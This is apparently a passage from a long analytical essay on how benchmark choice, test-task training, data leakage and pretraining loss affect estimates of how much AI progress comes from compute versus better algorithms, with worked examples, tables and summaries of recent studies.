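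*BenchScope* (2026) measured how much the choice of benchmarks affects rankings, using a leaderboard of 4,576 models and six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96, so including both counts nearly the same information twice. Removing MMLU-Pro left about 97% of model pairs in the same order, but the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. With three benchmarks, chosen because they overlapped little, only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. Across many combinations, the choice of benchmarks changed the ranking more than the choice of weights did.

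These changes in rank do not translate directly into a share of performance due to compute. They matter most for methods that match models of equal capability, because a different set of benchmarks would match different models. They also show that a high combined score can reveal little about a single skill, since the model ranked first on all six benchmarks combined was 441st in mathematics.

### Why the tests seem to agree

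Supporters of a single score point out that models good at one test are usually good at the others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90.

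The correlations with the ECI are high partly because each benchmark is included in the index. All the correlations are also higher because models have improved at nearly everything over time. Suppose two unrelated skills each improve by one unit a year, and individual models vary around both trends with a standard deviation of 0.5. The skills would have a correlation of 0.92 in a sample of models spread evenly over six years, but only 0.25 among models from a single year. The correlation is higher in the longer sample only because the release dates span a wider range.

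Epoch AI warns that its METR results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests the understanding of long stories, has results only for models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other tests. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

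The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the tests agree on the split between compute and algorithms. Scores on one test could rise mainly because developers used more compute, and scores on another mainly because they found better methods. As long as compute grew and methods improved at steady rates, the two tests would still rank models in nearly the same order.

Statistical methods that look for a common factor have the same difficulty. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It concluded that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, which is as much a reason to want different tests as to trust a single number.

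That common factor may largely be model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the individual tasks in BBH and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for parameter count. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than the scaling-law method it was meant to improve on.

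If Kearns is right, what a combined score measures depends partly on which models are included. When the models differ mainly in size, the skills that grow with size dominate the common factor, so a regression on compute will show a large effect of compute. A set of similarly sized models from different years would give more weight to the skills that better methods improved.

### The coding dimension

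Some differences between models remain despite the shared trend. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those predicted from its overall capability. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude models tended to do better than predicted. On GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

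Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had found a similar pattern using principal component analysis. The first component was close to the general score. The second separated models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest, a profile so common among Anthropic's models that he called it "Claudiness".

A general score mixes the two dimensions. If a developer concentrated on coding and doubled its efficiency there, the gain in the index would depend on how many coding tests it included. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly addresses this problem. But it scales them all to the same level as the general index, so they show which models are relatively strong at mathematics, but not whether the field as a whole has improved more at mathematics than at coding.

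The limits of a single score are especially clear when people are scored alongside models, as in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles like ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking can reproduce both patterns, so the paper uses four skills instead of one. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* also separates several skills, relates them to model size and training data, and finds that the best use of compute differs between skills.

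### Whether a unit is always the same size

The arbitrary zero and unit don't affect the compute factor. Doubling every capability value would double both k and the yearly rise in b, so their ratio would stay the same. But the factor does depend on a unit being the same size everywhere on the scale, so the earlier objection that AI capability has no good y-axis still applies.

The spacing between models in the ECI comes from the curve researchers choose to convert scores into capability. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, the data would still rank the models but would no longer determine the distances between them.

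Ho and colleagues tested a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, as an alternative to the S-curve. It fitted the scores just as well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864. A rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 85% to 95% on the straight line, but on the S-curve the second rise counts three times as much. Two equally good fits can therefore space the models differently, although other benchmarks limit the disagreement, since a model that scores 90% on one test may score 50% on a harder one.

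This matters for the sixfold estimate because k and the growth of the frontier come from different parts of the scale. The Llama models that set k were released by mid-2024, and none is a reasoning model. The leading models after September 2024 were all reasoning models with higher capability. Suppose the frontier's true growth was 0.37 units a year and the S-curve exaggerated it by half, to 0.55. With the same k and the same growth in compute, the yearly compute factor would fall from about 6 to 2, and algorithms' share of the gain would fall from 54% to 31%.

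Epoch AI replies in its FAQ that the index's scale is linear in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It agrees that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves, and that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. But it defends using the index to compare rates of progress, such as whether it rose faster this year than last.

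The reply has some outside support. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which suggests that the scale is not wildly uneven. But METR's scale stretches some ranges of difficulty, so the agreement can't show that the index's units are equal. Direct matching doesn't need equal units, but its estimates vary far more.

### Leaving benchmarks out

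One can test how much the choice of benchmarks matters by removing some and repeating the whole analysis. Ho and colleagues repeated part of theirs, dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times and recalculating how fast the frontier rose. The median was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

That is reassuring about the overall trend but is weak evidence about the split. If dropping some tests merely shrank the scale, the frontier would rise more slowly and k would fall by the same proportion, so the compute factor would not change. But if the frontier's growth stayed at 0.55 while k fell from 0.20 to 0.12, the factor would rise several-fold. Random removal also tends to keep the mix of skills the same, so removing all the mathematics tests would be a stricter check than removing a random handful.

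No published study seems to have re-estimated the division between compute and algorithms after dropping benchmarks. A researcher could do this without new data, using the code Ho and colleagues released to recalculate k and b from knowledge tests alone, then from mathematics and coding tests. The main obstacle is that few models have been tested on enough benchmarks of each kind, especially the small models needed to measure k. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff said they planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks.

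The nearest substitute is to compare estimates made with two different indices. MIRI matched equally capable models using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a plain average of ten benchmarks. Its estimates range from 16-fold a year (the median) to 60-fold (a weighted average). Ho and colleagues used a similar method with another index and got a median of about tenfold. The choice of index may explain little of this difference, because the two analyses also used different models and capability levels, and MIRI did not exclude distilled models.

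MIRI's figures are about as unstable as the others. The yearly fall ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, depending on the capability level. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16.

The Artificial Analysis index also heavily weights recent tests and tasks that require using tools. In 2023 hardly any developers trained models for such tasks, so older models score poorly and newer ones seem to need far less compute to match them. MIRI accepts this because it wants to know how much compute developers need to reproduce the abilities people care about now. An index built from tests from 2023 would measure different abilities and would probably show slower progress.

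## Whether newer models were trained for the test

Combining many tests doesn't help if developers have prepared their newer models for most of them. The resulting score gains become part of the period effect in a regression, so a researcher would count them as algorithmic progress.

Training on the test task uses only knowledge of the kind of question a benchmark asks. For example, a developer might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training text. Google and Meta prepared Gemma and Llama 3 more subtly, by choosing the mix of training text partly by how trial models scored on benchmarks. This differs from cheating, where a benchmark's own questions leak into the training text and a model can memorise the answers.

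### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested how much of recent progress came from such preparation. They took 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and scored them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention these practices at about that time. Their regression was

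score = r + α × max(0, log(C) − c) + θ × (newer model)

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c marks the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute, like δ in the earlier regressions, but measured in percentage points instead of log-odds.

The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, the gap had shrunk to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

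The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored no better than chance gained more than ten points. One would expect this if the newer models had already had similar training. The result held when the researchers moved the dividing date by two months in either direction and when they repeated the analysis with 36 chat models.

The practice requires very little extra compute. For Llama 2 7B, three passes through the multiple-choice material add less than 0.005% to training compute, and three through the mathematics material add about 0.03%.

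### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the newer models' lead, older models given practice should gain a similar lead over the same models without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the larger pre-November 2023 models and compared them with the originals. The fine-tuned versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models did. When both groups then received further practice, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

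The researchers also changed the question format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual scoring program checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. MMLU instead lists the options by letter, and the model picks one. The table shows the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points.

| Test | Usual form | MMLU's form | MMLU's form, after equal practice |
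|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

On other tests, the newer models had a significant advantage only when the questions were rewritten in MMLU's multiple-choice format. When the researchers scored MMLU by the probability of each continuation, the gap fell below one point. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, but not much more knowledgeable. Leaked MMLU questions can't explain this pattern, since memorising them would not help a model with reformatted questions from other tests.

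### What happens to the split

If equal practice removes a fraction f of the period effect and leaves the compute slope unchanged, the compute factor falls from M to M^(1−f). On the earlier hypothetical test B, M was 10 and compute's share of the gain was 67%. If half the period effect came from practice, the factor would fall to 3.2 and compute's share would rise to 80%. If all of it did, the factor would fall to 1 and compute would account for the whole gain.

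On MMLU and GSM8K, f is close to 1, but it is lower on some of the newer tests that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried in an appendix. The gap vanished on GPQA and MUSR, but it fell by 40% on BBH, 33% on MATH Level 5 and 19% on MMLU-Pro. It remained statistically significant on the last two.

Those are the two tests that Mertens and colleagues used. Applying these percentages to their compute factors for shared progress gives:

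| Test | Original factor | Reduction in the gap | Adjusted factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.5 | 19% | 5.1 |
| MATH Level 5 | 11 | 33% | 5.0 |

The difference between the two tests disappears, which fits Mertens and colleagues' suggestion that some developers targeted mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, compute's share of the combined growth from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would rise only from 81% to 84%. The calculation is rough because the reductions come from a different set of models and are in percentage points instead of log-odds.

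It may also understate the effect of practice on MMLU-Pro, because most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the gap after practice fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Training models on practice examples also changes the apparent effect of compute. Among the older models, a straight line relating MMLU scores to the logarithm of compute accounted for 63% of the variation before this training and 95% after training on 64,000 examples. Before the training, many small models scored no better than guessing, and scores began to rise only at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Afterward, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A researcher who tested only models without this training would conclude that compute made no difference below 10²² FLOP.

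The same adjustment removed differences between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked much more efficient than Llama 2 and Pythia, but all three families followed similar trends once they had equal training for the test. Some of the developer advantages that Mertens and colleagues estimated could therefore also reflect training for the test.

### Limits of the adjustment

None of the 56 models used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and all of them predate the first reasoning models. The finding that the gap vanished is also imprecise. In a related analysis, the researchers estimated that the newer models' remaining lead on GSM8K was zero, but with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real improvement of six points would be compatible with that result.

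Equal practice can also hide real progress. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples teach mathematics as well as the test format. If an older model learns from them what a newer model learned during pretraining, their scores will match even though the newer model's original training was better. This matters less for MMLU. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that its practice set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, which would teach a model few of the facts that MMLU tests.

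Many newer models are small for the amount of text they trained on, which should make them use training compute less efficiently. Yet after practice, they matched older models trained with the same amount of compute. Llama 3 8B, for instance, performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which used a similar amount of compute. Something other than practice may have offset this inefficiency.

### When preparation is real progress

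But a model that has learned to do a useful kind of task is arguably better, whatever the developer's motive. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training for the test wrong. They compare it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let every athlete do this, and the researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how far the gains carry over to other tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested this. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trained models on the top 10% of the text. They trained more than 500 models, most of them to measure how the benefit changed with compute.

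Choosing training text that resembled ten standard benchmarks improved performance as much as using 1.8 to 2.8 times the compute with strong existing filters. Compared with unfiltered text, the gain was equivalent to 10.4 times the compute on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, but only 1.8 times on WinoGrande. The same change to the training data can therefore look like a large or a small algorithmic advance, depending on the benchmark.

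The researchers then tested models with 7 billion parameters on the ten benchmarks and on 39 others:

| Training text chosen to resemble | Average on the ten | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| The ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| General examples of good text (an existing filter) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on them but lowered scores on the others by about two points. Targeting the 39 varied benchmarks did not lower scores on untargeted tests, and the resulting models did at least as well on the ten standard benchmarks as models trained with the existing filter. In smaller experiments, scores on the ten hardly changed as the number of targets rose from one to five, then improved as the researchers added more.

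The reply therefore holds when developers prepare a model for a wide range of tasks, or when the test closely resembles work that people want done. It is weak when the model has learned to pick lettered answers to multiple-choice questions, a skill with little use outside tests.

Even useful preparation can distort the compute factor, which assumes that a developer with old methods can catch up only by using more compute. On MMLU, that developer could close most of the gap by training on practice questions, using a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training. The preparation is therefore worth much less compute than the factor implies. The gain is also largely one-off, because a model that has had enough practice benefits little from more.

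### More benchmarks and reasoning models

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's own practice questions. On average, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and about 88% after. A single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after, and that factor increased with pretraining compute.

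If this pattern holds more widely, estimates of how much progress is due to compute and how much to algorithms differ between benchmarks partly because some models were better prepared for the tests than others. But the researchers compared rankings and did not estimate the shares due to compute and algorithms. Their largest models had 14 billion parameters.

Wang and Heckel applied the idea to models trained for mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning before a test was unreliable for this purpose because scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the fine-tuning data. They instead used a short course of reinforcement learning in two stages. They trained each model first on one problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second stage, they rewarded the model when its answer agreed with the majority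 of its attempts.

In published results, specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After the base model and the specialised versions all received the same reinforcement learning, that lead almost disappeared. With a small Llama model, the gap on MATH500 between the base and a specialised version fell from 49 points to 6.

Models that practise on the test's own questions could overfit to them. To check for this, Wang and Heckel had models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same on both halves.

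Wang and Heckel's conclusion that many reported reasoning gains are artifacts of familiarity with the test is harder to accept. The specialised models got much of their advantage from reinforcement learning or worked examples in mathematics, and the adjustment gave the base model more reinforcement learning in mathematics. The base model's improvement shows that a little additional training can reproduce the gain, but not that the gain is only familiarity with the test. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which leaves little room for the long chains of thought that help reasoning models most.

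DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead even under these conditions. DeepSeek distilled it from a much larger reasoning model, so that lead depends partly on the larger model's compute.

### Leaked, new and private questions

Leaked questions can inflate apparent progress, as practice can, because only models trained after a test is published can have seen its questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, a sign that it may have seen the questions in training.

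*AlgoBench* (2026) looked for similar signs in coding, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Scores were higher on problems published in earlier years, between 2020 and 2024. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would the problems getting harder over time.

Testing a model on new questions is a more direct check. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 94.5% on the 2026 AIME, a drop of less than one question out of 30. Leaked 2025 answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 2025 score, although the 2026 questions may also have been public before training ended. The comparison can't detect training aimed at AIME-style problems, because both years have the same kind of question.

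Keeping a test's questions private prevents memorisation but has the same limitation, because developers can still prepare models for the format. The organisers of Hugging Face's leaderboard considered GPQA free of leaks because access to its questions is restricted. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models still outscored older ones trained with equal compute on GPQA, but the lead vanished after the models were trained on other multiple-choice questions.

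Developers' own checks for leaks also don't rule out this kind of preparation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark questions, looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and tasks with similar content. Such a check can find reused questions, but the training set is still meant to improve the skill that command-line benchmarks measure.

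Extra training can move a recent model far up a leaderboard without new pretraining. Mercor (2026), which runs the APEX-Agents benchmark of professional work, reports that the open model GLM-4.7 rose from 17th place to fourth after the company Applied Compute trained it further. The new version also used four times as many tokens per attempt, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better preparation and how much from using more compute to answer.

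No published study seems to have given recent frontier models equal practice and then re-estimated how much of their performance is due to compute. Many new benchmarks have no practice set, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The developers could run the experiment by giving an old and a new base model the same further training, then comparing them on tasks that neither had practised.

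## Pretraining loss compared with benchmark scores

Pretraining loss avoids several problems with benchmarks. It has no maximum score, no answer key that can contain mistakes, and no multiple-choice format that developers can train models on. Developers can also measure it on private text that never enters the training data. But loss describes a model only at the end of pretraining, and developers now get much of their improvement from later training. Switching between the two measures changes how much of the gain researchers attribute to compute and, for some pairs of models, which one counts as better.

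### The case for loss

To measure loss, a developer gives a model some text and looks up the probability that the model assigned to each token that came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model sees the first three words, and the developer records the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

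loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence from training a model to compress a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. In 机器之心's account, Pachocki also gives practical reasons to prefer loss to benchmarks. Loss covers a broad range of abilities in one number, does not saturate as easily as a benchmark, and can give early warning of abilities that no test has yet detected. Developers can also measure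 it before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models from GPT-3.5 onward, it has measured the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model has reached 0.732. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

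In earlier research, Du et al. (2024) tested models on 12 varied datasets and found that loss predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all those tasks. A researcher using only those tasks would have missed improvements in models whose loss was still above the threshold.

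In the study by Lourie and colleagues described earlier, however, the link between loss and benchmark scores was close to linear for only 18 of 46 tasks. Researchers may also be able to relate benchmark scores smoothly to compute without using loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. When they kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests and extrapolated better than the previous approach. This method is harder to apply to published models because they vary widely in that ratio.

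### A floor instead of a ceiling

Loss can't fall to zero on real text, because a writer or programmer could often have continued in more than one way. Nobody knows the lowest attainable loss on OpenAI's code. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki lists this unknown floor among four weaknesses of the measure. The unknown floor affects estimates of how much performance is due to compute in much the same way as an unknown ceiling on a benchmark.

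Suppose a developer's old methods gave a loss of 1.00 with 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.90 with 10²⁵. A new model, trained with better methods and 10²⁶ FLOP, has a loss of 0.76. To find the compute factor, a researcher has to extend the old curve down to 0.76. The usual formula is

loss − E = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and E is the floor. For any floor below 0.76, the researcher can choose A and α so that the curve passes exactly through both old results. The table shows how much the answer depends on that choice.

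| Assumed floor E | Compute the old methods need to reach 0.76 | Compute factor | Compute's share of the gain from 0.90 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶·⁶ | 4.0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 10²⁶·⁹ | 8.5 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 10²⁷·² | 15 | 46% |
| 0.7 | 10²⁸·⁰ | 93 | 34% |

The choice matters most when the new model's loss is close to the floor. A developer can narrow the range by training more models with the old methods and seeing where the curve begins to flatten. Outsiders usually can't, because developers have published very few losses together with compute.

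### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) plots the losses of OpenAI's base models against their release dates and fits two connected straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

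The losses and dates show that pretraining improved much faster, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues shows why that matters. With its exponent of 0.057, unchanged methods would need about 20 times the compute to bring the loss down from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. OpenAI could have done this in many ways:

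| Growth in compute | Compute factor from better methods | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1 | 100% |
| 4.5-fold | 4.5 | 50% |
| 2-fold | 10 | 23% |

The two losses are the same in all three rows. The figure of 20 is rough because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to different text and this version of it has no term for irreducible loss.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers an explanation that involves both research and compute. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model called Spud and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In this account, OpenAI had also acquired far more compute than its earlier pretraining runs used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs over the next five or six months. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't insist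 that it is true. If it is right, dating improvements by model release makes two years of steady research look like a sudden advance, and the extra compute came too soon afterwards for a regression on date to separate its effect from that of the research.

Benchmark scores and pretraining loss improved at different times. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet the ECI began rising faster during this period, in 2024. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more answering compute at about the same time. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend.

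METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest one reason in a research note that Techkoll describes. Models may differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use additional output tokens. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, but only better prediction lowers loss. If OpenAI's models improved mainly at using additional tokens until 2025 and mainly at prediction in 2026, the indices could rise steadily while loss stayed flat and then dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than reports.

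The same difference gives loss one advantage over benchmarks. A model can't lower its measured loss by writing a longer answer, so growth in the compute used to answer questions can't inflate an estimate of algorithmic progress based on loss.

Anthropic's losses fell more evenly than OpenAI's. 机器之心 gives 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The yearly fall was about 0.018 in the first period and 0.031 in the second, only 1.7 times as fast even with the unreleased model included. METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat before 2026.

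### Changes in loss that do not reflect ability

Loss depends on the text used to measure it, and OpenAI uses its own code. If OpenAI trained newer models on more code, their loss on this text would fall even if they did not get better at predicting other text. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this objection and suggested that the curve's shape could also be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is a small sample. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the sample explains the shape but doesn't rule it out.

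Loss also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, because it is an average per token. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before would have a loss of 0.90 instead of 0.81, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. Without a correction, this change could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

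Kaplan points to other choices that can raise a model's loss without making the finished model worse. They include how the developer reduces the learning rate near the end of pretraining, whether the model trains on objectives other than predicting the next token, and whether the test text has the same format as the training text. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

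Kaplan is concerned that developers would make such choices to stay above an agreed limit on loss. The choices also affect measurement when nobody intends to mislead. Under the 2020 scaling law, a change of format that added 0.01 to a loss of 0.90 would look like a 1.2-fold reduction in compute. If the loss were 0.25, which is closer to Anthropic's figures, the same increase would look like a twofold reduction.

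Losses are even harder to compare between companies, because each company measured its model on its own codebase. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 therefore don't show which model predicts better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that one can compare the slopes but not the levels. Even then, the result depends on whether one uses absolute or proportional changes. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.042 (15%), from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell by 0.143 (16%), from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's improvement was more than three times as large in absolute terms but about the same in proportion. If Anthropic's code is easier to predict, the proportional figures are closer to the truth, though they could also be distorted if the lowest achievable loss differs between the codebases.

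Pachocki accepts that comparisons between companies are difficult. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the leading developers. Their models would then be evaluated on the same text, but researchers would still have to adjust for different tokenizers and training objectives.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The figures below come from 机器之心, and where oaoage also gives them, the two sources agree after rounding.

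| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months with no measurable change in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

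Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so scores from different companies aren't strictly comparable. That doesn't affect the comparisons among OpenAI's models. The gaps between o1 and the two models without reasoning training also roughly match those on Epoch AI's public index.

Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much better pretraining raises the index score. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss is 0.028 lower. At that rate, o3's improvement in loss over GPT-4o would account for less than one of its 22 extra points. Longer answers and later training would account for nearly all the rest.

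But the rate doesn't hold for later models. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, which would add about 50 points at the same rate. The index rose by only 27, even though OpenAI presumably improved its post-training as well. A given fall in loss may add fewer points at higher levels of capability, or the newer models may have improved more at predicting OpenAI's code than at other tasks. Because the rate varies, a researcher can't use one fixed rate to convert a change in loss into index points, or to translate an estimate of the split from one measure to the other.

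Kaplan still considers loss useful because it helps Anthropic forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he thinks it reflects capability far better than total training compute does. Anthropic would keep it as an early warning alongside measures of the finished model. Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. The two largely agree on what loss measures, and disagree mainly about how much a limit on AI development should rely on it.

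### How each measure divides the gain

A researcher who judged GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5 by loss would conclude that only GPT-4.5 was a substantial improvement. They would naturally attribute it to pretraining compute, because GPT-4.5 is apparently a much larger model. A researcher who used the index would conclude that o3 improved the most, and would naturally attribute that to later training. Three models are too few for a regression, but a larger collection with many reasoning models would show the same contrast.

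Reinforcement learning can also distort the estimated relationship between compute and loss. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Total training compute doubles, but pretraining loss doesn't change. A researcher who relates loss to total compute would take this as evidence that compute has little effect, so an analysis of loss should count only pretraining compute. An analysis of benchmark scores should include both amounts, preferably as separate terms, because a unit of compute may improve scores more in one stage than in the other.

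A hypothetical example shows how the choice of measure affects the share of progress attributed to compute. Over two years, a developer uses 10 times as much pretraining compute, which adds 8 points on a capability index. Better pretraining methods are equivalent to another tenfold increase in compute and add 8 more points. Reinforcement learning adds 16 points.

| Measure | How the researcher counts reinforcement learning | Compute's share |
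|---|---|---|
| Loss | Not at all | 50% |
| Index | All due to better methods | 25% |
| Index | Half due to methods, half to compute | 50% |
| Index | All due to compute | 75% |

Compute's share is 50% when measured with loss, whatever caused the gain from reinforcement learning. With the index, it could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and few developers publish enough about their reinforcement learning to narrow the range. Loss therefore gives a more definite estimate, but only of how compute and methods contributed to better pretraining, not to better finished models.

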